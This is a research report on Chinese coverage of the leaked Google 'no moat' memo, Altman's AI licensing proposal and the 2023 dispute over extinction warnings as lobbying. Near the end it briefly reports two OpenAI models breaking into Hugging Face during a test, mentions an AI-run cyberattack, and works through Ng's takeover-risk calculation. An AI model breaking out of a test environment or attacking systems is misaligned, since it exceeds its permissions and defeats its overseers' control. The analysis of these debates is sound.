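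By 2026 open models had come much closer to the leaders, though mostly by a different route from the one Sernau described. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, judged that Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or even pulled ahead. The strongest closed models were still some months ahead of the best open ones. Sernau had expected small models and many individual contributors to prevail, but GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, was made by a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, and is larger than the Google model whose size Sernau had considered a handicap. According to IntuitionLabs, it has 744 billion parameters, although it uses only 40 billion at a time.

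Sernau had urged Google to publish the weights of small models, and it later did so with a family called Gemma. Google's *使用 LoRA 在 Keras 中微调 Gemma 模型*, a tutorial in Chinese, teaches developers to fine-tune a Gemma model with LoRA, the technique he had said Google was neglecting.

### The licences in the memo

Sernau uses the word "license" several times in the memo, always to mean a software licence, the terms on which the owner of a program or model lets others use it. Someone searching the memo for the origins of the policy debate could mistake these for references to government licensing. Meta's licence for LLaMA prohibited commercial use. Sernau thought this mattered less to individuals than to companies, because individuals could claim personal use and were unlikely to be prosecuted. He also noted that people could share a LoRA correction separately from the original weights, and considered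 such files independent of Meta's licence.

None of this concerns government permission to develop AI. Like the English word "licence", 许可证 can mean either a software licence or an official permit. A translator can make the government's involvement clear by writing 牌照, a common word for permits to operate a business.

Sernau did not discuss government licences, but his memo bears on them. He wrote that Google's and OpenAI's control over the use of their models was "a fiction", because anyone with an unapproved purpose could choose a free model instead. If he was right, a licence for OpenAI would do little about models that people had already downloaded. This implies that licensing would be ineffective, whereas Techdirt objected that it would favour the companies that held licences.

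The memo can explain why a worried company might want a regulatory moat, but Sernau recommended something close to the opposite. He wanted Google to lead the open-source community and accept some loss of control. If Google had taken his advice in 2023, a law restricting open releases could have got in its way.

### Traces of Chinese versions

Seventeen Chinese-language searches for the memo, several naming particular outlets, found no dated Chinese translation. This is weak evidence about how many existed, because outside search engines cover WeChat poorly and could easily have missed translations there. The searches did find one Chinese-language text and English summaries of two Chinese posts.

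The two summaries are on BestHub, a site that condenses and republishes other people's posts. They are undated, and some of their content may not come from the Chinese writers. Both give the second half of the memo's title as "OpenAI also has none". This unusual English matches the Chinese 我们没有护城河，OpenAI也没有 word for word. The match suggests that the two writers used the same Chinese title, or very similar ones.

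Programmer DD's *Can Open‑Source LLMs Overtake Google and OpenAI in the AI Arms Race?* follows the memo's headings almost one by one, so the original post may have been close to a full translation. The headline turns Sernau's assertion into a question. In the text, Google and OpenAI "didn't win" the competition, but Sernau wrote only that they were not positioned to win it. Chinese verbs have no tense, so translation back into English may have turned the forecast into a result.

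The summary changes the meaning more when it lists "responsible release practices" among the advantages of open source. Sernau had listed "responsible release" among the problems that open source had made irrelevant, since whole websites already offered image models without restrictions. Readers of the summary would think that open developers had found a responsible way to release models, when Sernau's point was that nobody could stop unrestricted releases.

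*Google's Internal Memo*, from Continuous Delivery 2.0, lists the SemiAnalysis article and a *Washington Post* report as references and appears to be an edited translation (编译) of the two. The summary mentions that SemiAnalysis confirmed the document was authentic but omits that SemiAnalysis disagreed with it. A reader could easily mistake the authentication for agreement with the memo's argument.

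According to the same summary, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, decided to delay sharing research in response to pressure from open source. The Decoder dates that change to February 2023, but the LLaMA weights did not leak until 3 March, so Dean cannot have been reacting to the models that Sernau described. The summary also names open source as the true winner of the race, whereas Sernau's "one clear winner" was Meta, because volunteers around the world were improving its model for free.

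### The Economist's leader on CSDN

The Chinese text is a post on the developers' platform CSDN that reproduces The Economist's editorial *A stochastic parrot in every pot?* (2023), from the issue of 13 May, with a translation after each English paragraph. The introduction calls it "this issue's bilingual article", so it probably belongs to a series for people learning English. The post gives the magazine's date but not its own, so it is evidence of what a Chinese version of the editorial contained, but not of what Chinese readers saw in May 2023.

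| Item | Date | Headline | Type | SemiAnalysis's disagreement | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist on CSDN | Original 13 May 2023, post undated | 每口锅里都会有一只随机鹦鹉? | Full translation of a comment on the memo | Absent | Open AI is harder to regulate |
| Programmer DD | Undated | *Can Open‑Source LLMs Overtake Google and OpenAI in the AI Arms Race?* | English summary of a Chinese post that follows the memo closely | Absent | Absent |
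| Continuous Delivery 2.0 | Undated | *Google’s Internal Memo: "We Have No Moat, Neither Does OpenAI"* | English summary of a Chinese post that draws on two sources | Absent | Absent |

The leader's headline alludes to "a chicken in every pot", an old American promise of prosperity, and to "stochastic parrot", critics' name for a language model that repeats patterns without understanding them. The Chinese headline loses both allusions by translating the words literally, as a question about whether every pot will contain a random parrot. Readers had to rely on the question below it: what does a leaked Google memo reveal about the future of AI?

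The rest of the leader is fairly balanced. It explains the LLaMA leak and LoRA, then reports that not everyone agrees with the memo. It points out that people still pay for Photoshop and Windows although much of the internet runs on free software, and that comparing AI systems is notoriously hard. The translation keeps these doubts, along with the statement that the memo came from a single author within Google. Neither version includes SemiAnalysis's warning that this author did not speak for the company.

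Both versions call the author unknown, although Love and colleagues had named Sernau eight days earlier. The translator repeated the magazine's mistake, which also persisted in English. Almost two years later, Zemlin (2025) still attributed the memo to "an unnamed Google AI engineer" in *We Have No Moat*, a post for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects.

The worst errors are in three paragraphs on LoRA that the annotator added. The annotator calls the original model a PLM, which here means "pre-trained language model", but expands the abbreviation as "Programmable Logic Matrice" and translates that into Chinese, apparently confusing it with a term from electronics. The annotator also claims that the most important parameters in the original model are low-rank, but LoRA's low-rank assumption applies only to the correction that fine-tuning adds. The rest of the explanation,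 including the two small matrices and the frozen original, is right.

The translation's other errors are smaller. The translator twice rendered "training" as 培训, a word for teaching people, though other sentences use 训练, the usual term for models. The leader predicted that access to AI would be "far more democratised than seemed possible even a year ago", which the translator weakened to more democratised than a year ago. The magazine also misspelled the technique LoRA as LoRa, the name of an unrelated radio technology, and the translator copied the mistake, though the annotator's own paragraphs spell it correctly.

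### Regulation before and after the hearing

The CSDN text does connect the memo with regulation, but in the opposite direction from Techdirt. The Economist welcomed open-source AI because it made monopoly by a few companies less likely, but warned that criminals and propagandists could adapt the models too, that Western attempts to keep powerful AI from hostile regimes would fail, and that AI would be harder to regulate "because the genie is out of the bottle". The translation keeps all of this without softening it, even the remark about hostile regimes, which a Chinese reader could take as a prediction that American restrictions on China would fail.

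The leader presents the lack of a moat as a difficulty for regulators, while Techdirt saw it as a reason for companies to want regulation. Both could be true, since a company could ask for rules that would burden its rivals even though they failed to control open models. But Techdirt's reading depends on a claim about what the companies want, which the leader doesn't make.

Altman testified twelve days after the leak, so no early version could have used the memo to explain his testimony. A writer could still have linked the memo to AI policy in general. *What the Open Source AI Insurgency Means for Google and OpenAI*, an issue of the English newsletter The AI Breakdown from the days after the leak, asked in its subtitle whether the memo should change how people think about AI policy. It also noted that the White House had left Zuckerberg out of a meeting on AI.

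No dated Chinese item found from those twelve days makes even this general connection. The leader was written before the hearing, but its Chinese version could be from any time afterwards, and neither BestHub summary mentions regulation. It is therefore unclear when a Chinese text first connected the memo with the licensing plan. Techdirt's argument relied on Altman's testimony as well as the memo, so Chinese reports on the hearing are more likely to contain it than translations of the memo are.

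## Chinese reports and commentary on the licensing proposals

Searches found three Chinese accounts of the May 2023 hearing: a long transcript, a news summary that survives only in English, and an entry in a law firm's monthly briefing. None of them accuses Altman of wanting licences to protect OpenAI. The transcript includes several senators' worries about large companies. The editor left these out of the key points at the top, which report that Altman wanted licences without mentioning any doubts.

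### The May hearing in three versions

The transcript appeared on 18 May 2023 on Wenxuecity, a website for Chinese speakers overseas, with four key points taken from it by the editor. The first is that Altman expects AI to affect many jobs but also to create better ones. The second explains why OpenAI releases imperfect systems gradually instead of building a very powerful one in secret. The third covers the licence, safety standards and independent audits, and the fourth covers users' right to keep their data out of training. The points follow the order of the four answers they come from, so the licence's third place need not mean that it seemed less important than jobs. But the editor could have put it first and still followed the order of the hearing, because Altman had already proposed licences in his opening statement, before anyone asked him about jobs.

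According to the third point, the new agency would license 超过一定规模的功能, "functions above a certain scale". Altman had said efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. Since 功能 often means a product feature, a reader could think companies would need permission for individual features. The translation of Altman's opening statement is clearer and refers to AI models above a capability threshold.

The full transcript also includes the exemption for smaller developers, which Altman discusses in his answers to Ossoff and Welch. It includes the senators' doubts as well, including Blumenthal's about big companies and Hawley's about captured agencies. Booker points out that Microsoft backs OpenAI and Google backs Anthropic, and he finds so much power in so few companies frightening. The translator used the everyday word 控制 (control) for Hawley's complaint. The technical term for regulatory capture,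 监管俘获, does not appear, so readers searching for that term would not find this transcript.

The Chinese text omits one of the clearest statements of the objection, Marcus's warning to Welch about regulatory capture, and goes straight from Altman's answer to Blumenthal. The editor cut almost everything Marcus and Montgomery said, whatever the subject, so he or she probably did not set out to suppress that remark. The editor also cut Montgomery's opposition to a new agency but kept Booker's reference to it. Altman speaks next, so a reader could think he was the one who opposed an agency.

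Wenxuecity names no source for the transcript, and searches for an earlier copy found none. Someone probably worked from a recording, because the transcript misspells Senator Durbin as "Duben" and the music service Napster as "Nasper", the kind of mistakes speech-recognition software makes. The site does republish mainland articles, and in June 2024 it carried and credited 腾讯科技's *奥特曼谈AI的机遇与人类自我反思,顺便夸了中国* (2024), an interview with Altman from the technology channel of the Chinese company Tencent. That does not show that Tencent produced the earlier transcript. Tencent's writer called Altman 奥特曼, whereas the transcript keeps his name in Latin letters, so a search under any of the usual Chinese spellings (奥特曼, 奥尔特曼 and 阿尔特曼) could miss the transcript.

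*Why OpenAI’s Sam Altman Calls for Licensing Powerful AI Models*, the news summary from the software developers' site 21CTO, puts the licence first. The post survives only in a shortened English version on BestHub, which also condensed the two Chinese posts about the Google memo, so the Chinese wording is unknown. The summary mentions the capability threshold and the audits but not the exemption or any objections. It reports that the senators, who had been hostile to Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos at earlier hearings, praised Altman, but it omits Blumenthal's and Hawley's reservations. It also twice gives GPT-4 as an example of a system whose developer would need a licence, which contradicts what Altman told Hirono.

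The third account is a briefing on AI law and regulation in May by 植德 (2023), a Chinese law firm known in English as Merits & Tree. The hearing is listed fifth of eight items on regulation, after a House hearing on copyright. The item's heading gives Altman's position and the title of the hearing but does not mention licences. The firm listed the European Union's draft AI Act separately, under new legislation, and accurately left the hearing out of that category because it had produced no bill.

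| Account | Date | What comes first | Threshold | Exemption for smaller developers | Worry that rules favour large companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxuecity, transcript | 18 May 2023 | Jobs; the licence is third | In the key points and the text | In the text only | In the text only |
| 21CTO, news summary | Undated | The licence | Included | Absent | Absent |
| 植德, heading in a legal briefing | Covers May 2023 | The title of the hearing | Not in the heading | Not in the heading | Not in the heading |

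English-language criticism was easy to find by then, and BigDATAwire mentioned the disagreement in its headline. But English-language reports also led with the proposal. SecurityWeek ran an Associated Press story under the headline *ChatGPT’s Chief Testifies Before Congress, Calls for New Agency*, so 21CTO's emphasis on the licence may have come from an English source.

### Three Chinese words for "licence"

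The Wenxuecity translator used 许可证 for the licence and 许可 for granting it. 许可 is the term used in Chinese administrative law and suggests an official permit with legal conditions.

People use 牌照 for permits in banking, online payments and telecommunications, where the state admits few companies and a permit can be worth a great deal of money. It also means a car's number plate, which several large Chinese cities ration. A headline with 牌照 would therefore hint at scarcity, and so at the critics' argument. 执照 sounds more routine. Every registered business has a 营业执照 (business licence), and drivers receive a 驾驶执照 (driving licence) after passing a test, so the word would make Altman's plan sound like ordinary paperwork or a check of competence.

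The Wenxuecity transcript uses neither alternative. It is the only one of the three accounts that shows how a Chinese writer translated "licence", and one translator's choice is not enough to tell whether Chinese editors generally preferred the neutral word.

To a Chinese lawyer, 许可 could suggest permission to offer a service. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) advised that the provider of a service like ChatGPT might need a value-added telecommunications business permit. The firm reasoned that ChatGPT is more like a platform that publishes information than a search engine, because it composes its answers instead of finding and ranking existing pages. On that reasoning, a company that trained a model and used it only for internal research would not need the permit.

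China's rules for generative AI make a similar distinction. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办) approved its interim measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), a week after the Senate hearing, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, and they exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers must obtain a permit where another law requires one, but the measures do not create a new permit for training models. Altman wanted to license development as well as release. A reader who understood his 许可证 (licence) as the familiar kind of permit would have underestimated how early the American government could intervene under his proposal.

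### Altman's talk in Beijing

On 10 June 2023 Altman spoke by video link at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a preview published the day before, called it his first speech to a Chinese audience and announced a live stream on Weibo and WeChat.

The reports led with international cooperation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023), which Caixin Global republished the same day, opened with Altman's view that China should play a key role in making powerful AI safe. Two days later, Li's *OpenAI CEO*, published on the industry site JW Insights, used almost the same opening and took a quotation from Bloomberg. The two articles therefore reflect one newsroom's judgement of what mattered in Altman's speech.

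The English edition of Global Times gave more prominence to the scientists at the conference who feared that AI could escape control. Some of them wanted an international legal framework and saw American "decoupling", the cutting of technological ties with China, as an obstacle to one. *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), published in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, described controlling AI as potentially one of the most urgent scientific challenges of the century. It also reported Altman's forecast that AI would surpass human experts in almost every field within a decade.

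These articles are in English, although Li's article credits a Chinese original, so they are better evidence of what Chinese publishers told foreigners than of what people in China read. They present Altman as someone to work with on a shared danger.

In Beijing he invited China to help write the rules, but he had emphasized American leadership to the senators. In the Wenxuecity transcript, he calls that leadership critical and says the chip supply chain and Washington's influence over the companies could help the United States set standards that other countries would then have to join. The two messages are compatible, because American standards would still work better with China's agreement.

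Searches found no dated Chinese report on Blumenthal and Hawley's September framework, even though it included provisions on China. External search engines cover WeChat poorly, so Chinese media may have reported on the framework there.

### Commercial interest

The searches found no named Chinese commentator who attributed Altman's proposal to OpenAI's commercial interest. The nearest argument came a year later and was about Chinese companies. Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open Source AI Models* (2024) described a dispute between Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu, and Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company 360. Li expected closed models to win as the technology advanced. At a Harvard forum in April 2024, Zhou called claims that open models were inferior "nonsense". Baidu kept its own models closed and offered tools for building on them, and Caixin noted concerns that users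 would come to depend on the company and share their data with it.

Baidu's business is a reason to be cautious about Li's forecast, as OpenAI's position was with Altman's testimony. The forecast may still be right, and by 2026 the small lead of closed models over open ones gave both men some support. The two men disagreed about which kind of model would serve users better. The American critics' charge was more serious, because a licence could have denied customers that choice by keeping some models off the market.

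### Scientists and scholars who wanted controls

Chinese support for controls on AI is easier to document. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist who has led BAAI, signed the same March 2023 pause letter as Marcus and Bengio. Huang cannot have taken his concern from Altman's testimony. It was much older than ChatGPT, according to logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* In 2015 Huang wrote about a machine "superbrain" and was unsure whether people would meet angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, including models that nobody can interpret and a machine consciousness that nobody can control.

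Huang later put more weight on defences, arguing in a 2025 interview that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting a sharp spear. He also credited the pause letter with delaying GPT-5, which logogram finds implausible because OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime. His signature on the letter shows that he took the danger seriously enough to want a temporary stop, but not whether he wanted a permanent licensing agency.

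An October 2023 statement was closer to Altman's plan. It followed a meeting at Ditchley Park in England, where Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin gathered more than twenty scientists and governance experts. The Chinese version from 清华AIR, the Tsinghua University institute that Zhang Yaqin directed, lists him, Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng Yi among the signatories. The signatories wanted governments to prevent the worst outcomes from malicious or irresponsible developers and to restrain reckless competition. They also recommended mandatory registration for models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies.

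Altman's written statement had offered registration as an alternative to licensing, and he too wanted a threshold. The signatories were more explicit about open source than he had been with Ossoff. They had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, so their support is evidence that someone could want such rules for other reasons. But some of them worked in safety, and their statement called for public and private investment in that field, so they had interests of their own.

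Legal scholars proposed going further than registration. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates a draft law that a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in August 2023. The draft would have required developers and providers to get a permit for activities on a "negative list", a device familiar from China's rules on foreign investment. A national AI office would have run the system. The draft was unofficial and did not respond to Altman, but the group considered permits a reasonable tool three months after American critics had called them a moat.

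Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, could fit both of Andreessen's categories, Baptist and Bootlegger. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, he told an audience in Wuzhen that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He wanted legal limits on misuse and supervision of AI throughout its research, development and use. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells technology for securing AI systems, and logogram notes that this gives him some incentive to stress the danger. Whatever his motives, other researchers can test his claim that neural networks are unreliable.

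Logogram thinks such warnings are unlikely to be meant for foreign readers, although those readers sometimes suspect they are. Most of the speeches and articles were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Experts avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines but have considerable freedom on questions that the leadership has not settled. Some may also speak about safety to look farsighted, which logogram thinks is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Huang's long record makes this explanation less likely for him.

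Their concern has had a limited effect on Chinese policy. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents, and concluded that safety had become a legitimate policy concern but remained secondary to economic growth. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Yao and others launched in February 2025, mainly represents China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models in China, and it placed no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers.

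### Doubts about approval in advance

*大模型治理蓝皮报告* (2023), a report on governing large models, objected to approval in advance for reasons unrelated to protecting incumbents. The state research institute 中国信息通信研究院 published it in November with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The report argued that regulators could no longer rely on a single check before a technology's release, because AI systems change in ways that are hard to control, new versions arrive too fast for regulators to follow, and opaque models make it hard to establish who is responsible for harm. It preferred "agile governance", which adjusts as the technology develops. It listed several methods already in use in China, including filing algorithms with the authorities, evaluations and tracing problems after the event.

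This is a good argument against a permanent licence, but it is weaker against Altman's version, because his agency could revoke licences and would rely on independent audits. Revocation still depends on someone noticing that a model has become dangerous, and the problems of speed and opacity would make that difficult. The institute was discussing advance regulation in general, not the American proposal, so its report cannot be treated as a Chinese view of Altman's proposal.

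Some commentators were generous to China's own rules. In *新规出台,如何推动生成式人工智能发展向上向善* (李, 姚 and 欧, 2023), an opinion piece for the Chinese-language Global Times, Li Aijun wrote that the interim measures would help the industry grow healthily. Li compared one article to a "safe harbour", the kind of legal protection that Gans had wanted for American companies. But that article, as Li quotes it, requires providers who discover illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. The quoted text promises no immunity to companies that comply, so Li's comparison makes the measures sound gentler than the text does.

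### American dominance and the 2025 hearing

The Chinese writers found here who addressed American power wrote about other policies, although Altman's remarks to the Senate about American leadership would have given a Chinese critic plenty of material. *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (鲁, 田 and colleagues, October 2023), a report on international rules for AI, has one chapter on Chinese values in AI governance and another on China's part in making the rules. It deals with who would write the rules between countries, whereas the American critics were worried about who would write the rules inside the United States.

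The clearest example of the geopolitical reading is Global Times' coverage of Altman's return to the Senate in May 2025. 丁 (2025) reported the hearing under the headline *美四大科技巨头喊话美国政府:放开出口管制* (four American technology giants call on Washington to relax export controls). The article is milder than the headline. The executives warn that the controls could push other countries towards Chinese technology, and Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, says she fully understands the importance of national security.

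According to 丁, Altman had attracted attention in the American media for wanting as many countries as possible to adopt American technology, as they had adopted the iPhone and Google's search engine. 丁 also reported Altman's warning that America's lead over China was not large. 丁 did not mention licences or Altman's change of mind about them, although Lima-Strong had pointed out the change near the top of the English transcript.

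The choice of subject is understandable because export controls affect which chips Chinese companies can buy. 丁 added that Nvidia planned to offer a modified version of its H20 chip in China within two months. The article drew on the Associated Press, Reuters, *Fortune* and the *Washington Post*, so some of its emphasis may have come from them. But Chinese readers who remembered Altman's 2023 request would not have learned from the article that he had dropped it. He still held his new position in June 2026, when, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), he was preparing to argue against compulsory government approval of AI models before release and to ask for more federal money for testing.

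丁 also interviewed Liang Huaixin, a security scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. Liang blamed the American habit of treating technology too broadly as a matter of national security (泛安全化). Liang expected the policy to fail because other countries could develop their own technology while American companies were restricted. 丁's report that AMD and Nvidia expected to lose revenue supports the claim that the controls hurt American companies, but it does not show that the controls fail to limit China's access to advanced chips. The executives who criticised the controls also had sales to protect.

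Liang was not talking about licences, but his reasoning would count against seeing Altman's 2023 licensing plan as an instrument of American dominance, because the plan would have restricted American developers and left those in China free. That view fits Blumenthal and Hawley's framework better, since they combined licences at home with export controls against China.

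## Chinese coverage of the claim that extinction warnings were lobbying

By late October 2023, the English-language debate had moved from Altman's licensing proposal to the extinction warnings behind it. The prominent AI scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun said that large companies were using the fear of human extinction to win rules that suited them. Scientists who shared that fear replied publicly. Searches combining the main figures' Chinese names (吴恩达 for Ng, 杨立昆 for LeCun and 辛顿 for Geoffrey Hinton) with the words for lobbying, monopoly and extinction found no Chinese articles about the dispute from October to December 2023, but found several from 2026, when much the same dispute broke out.

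### The warning and the charge

The best-known warning was a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. More than 350 people signed it, including Hinton. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) noted that the signatories included top executives from three of the leading AI companies. These were Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

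The sentence does not mention licences, open models or any law, and someone who wanted only research funding could sign it. A critic who calls it lobbying has to connect it with something else the signatories asked for. That is easy with Altman, who had asked the Senate for licences two weeks earlier, but much harder with the university scientists.

Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made his charge in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* at the end of October. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he added that lobbyists were using this fear as a weapon to argue for laws that would badly damage open source.

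LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made his claim in an exchange with the physicist Max Tegmark, whose organisation had published the pause letter in March. Tegmark had written, on 29 October according to DailyAI, that mockery and corporate lobbying could not refute the arguments of people like Hinton. In his reply, which a forum user copied into the thread *Regulate Us!*, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He made a milder accusation against Tegmark, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. If they succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called the real catastrophe.

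The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* described the post as directed at Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but left out Tegmark. A Chinese writer who relied on that report could easily have presented LeCun's attack as unprovoked.

### Three claims in one charge

The charge that extinction warnings are lobbying combines three claims:

1. The danger is unreal.
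2. The companies that warn of it are insincere.
3. The rules they want would concentrate power in a few companies.

Each claim can be true without the others. An insurance salesman may exaggerate the risk of flooding in a town that does flood, so a buyer can't judge the risk from his insincerity. A chief executive may sincerely fear something that will never happen. And a rule can leave an industry with very few firms even when the danger is real and everyone who wrote the rule meant well, as Senator Graham's example of nuclear power suggests.

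LeCun held the first and third claims but only part of the second. When Ng's interview appeared, LeCun remarked that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was publishing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk". But he also wrote that "lying" was a big word that he hadn't used, and that he thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong. VentureBeat quoted both remarks in its account of the quarrel. LeCun attributed the leaders' behaviour to a superiority complex that made them think powerful AI was safe in their own hands but not in the public's. Elsewhere he called this attitude "incredibly arrogant", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

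Sincere people also lobby, but an article that quoted only "massive corporate lobbying" would make LeCun sound more certain of the executives' bad faith than he was.

Ng went further in the interview, saying that companies were *creating* the fear. He softened this slightly in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from late 2023, where he acknowledged that some people who promote such fears are sincere and then listed who gains from them. Large companies could win licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Non-profits could raise money to fight imaginary threats they had created, and individuals could collect speaking fees. The list is as broad as Andreessen's category of Bootleggers and has the same weakness.

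### What Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis answered

Hinton replied that his own career did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory", because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported the exchange on 1 November. Hinton's answer is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence against Ng's actual charge, because companies could be using sincere people as cover, as Andreessen had argued.

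Bengio answered the claim that the danger is unreal. He said LeCun had agreed that AI might plausibly reach human-level ability within a few years to a few decades, a timeline Bengio also accepted. "I think there's too much uncertainty, and the stakes are too high," he told Business Insider, though he did not think the systems of 2023 were close to threatening humanity's existence. So the two disagreed less about when human-level AI would arrive than about what to do beforehand. LeCun expected it to differ from today's language models, which would make rules based on those models premature, while Bengio thought waiting for certainty could mean waiting too long. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), which he presented to a Senate forum on 6 December, he illustrated the speed of change by noting that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

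Just before the quarrel, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other experts had asked companies and governments, in a joint paper, to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. This would have cost the leading laboratories the most, which is a reason to doubt that the request was made on their behalf.

Hassabis, one of the three executives LeCun had named, told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, but a denial from someone accused is weak evidence either way.

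None of these replies addresses the concentration of power. Hinton and Bengio could be right about the danger and still help bring about the outcome LeCun feared. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published the week of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, took up this issue. It argued that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and noted that even challengers to the leading companies were asking governments to step in.

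LeCun had interests of his own, and his boast about the one honest technology company also promoted his employer, Meta. But his salary there is not enough to explain his opinion, because he made the same accusation against Anthropic while reportedly preparing to leave. Anthropic had described a cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator had responded by demanding tougher rules. In The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he calls such studies questionable and says they serve to shut out open models.

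### What Ng wanted instead

Ng supported regulating applications of AI rather than the technology itself. In his Senate statement, he compared AI to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can drive a car and a 2-horsepower motor can run a blender, but either could power a machine in a weapons laboratory, so he thought it made sense to regulate the weapons and pointless to regulate motors by horsepower. For the same reason, he objected to measuring a model's risk by the computing power used to train it, as President Biden's executive order had just done and as Altman had suggested to Senator Ossoff.

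Ng wanted stricter rules for medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars. He also wanted obligations to grow with the number of people a product reached, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face more demands than a research project with 100. He called for large platforms to give information to government agencies, academics and journalists, and for more funding for the agencies that would study catastrophic risks. Most of this would burden big companies more than small ones. A Chinese article that cited Ng as an opponent of AI regulation would misrepresent him, although he did oppose rules that would stifle open source. He wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that he had made that case to governments at two international meetings in San Francisco that November.

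One weakness of the motor comparison is that a motor does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine, whereas Hinton and Bengio feared systems that might act by themselves. The two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, before they had any users, so rules that depend on a product's reach would not have covered them.

Ng also tried to put a number on the danger. He asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by "taking over" within 100 years, divided that event into steps and multiplied their probabilities:

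- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
- Other leading systems fail to notice or stop it: less than 1%.
- It gains the means to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

The product is 1 in 10 million. At that rate, he wrote, one would expect AI to cause extinction about once in a billion years.

He called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and the result depends heavily on them. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If companies train their leading systems in similar ways, a fault that turns one system against people may well be present in the others, which would then be poor protection against it. The second and third rows below use illustrative figures to show how much the result changes with the assumptions.

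| Assumptions | Goes rogue | Others fail to stop it | Gains the means | Result over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's upper limits | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Weaker safeguards | 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Similar faults in many systems | 1% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |

The method is still useful because it shows a sceptic and a believer which step they disagree about. Ng gave a low first figure because he thought advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that this knowledge is not enough to make a system behave, though such misbehaviour is still far from causing extinction.

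In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, Ng worried that exaggerated warnings were scaring young people away from the field.

### What a Chinese editor could have picked up in 2023

English-language outlets chose which of the three claims to emphasize before anyone translated the story. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) led with the claim that the danger is unreal, calling the threat overblown in its headline. Business Insider and TechNewsWorld emphasized insincerity. In Business Insider's headline, Ng accused Big Tech of cynically exaggerating, and TechNewsWorld's described companies as trying to "scare up profits". The Decoder led with LeCun's fear of a future that a few companies control. A Chinese version could have stressed any of the three by following its source.

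The searches found only one Chinese text from 2023. On 29 March, Founder Park (2023), a technology account on WeChat, published *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？是个好问题，但更像一场行为艺术*, about the pause letter. The headline calls the letter a good question but more like performance art, and the summary below it calls the affair the first big public-opinion "farce" (闹剧) of the period before artificial general intelligence. At least one Chinese writer was therefore mocking such warnings seven months before LeCun and Ng spoke. But calling the letter performance art accuses its signatories of empty display, not of seeking a favourable law.

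The technology outlet 极客公园 republished the article on the Sina news site during the later dispute, so that copy is dated 29 September 2026. A reader who relied on the date would mistake the article for a comment on that month's events.

### The charge in Chinese in 2026

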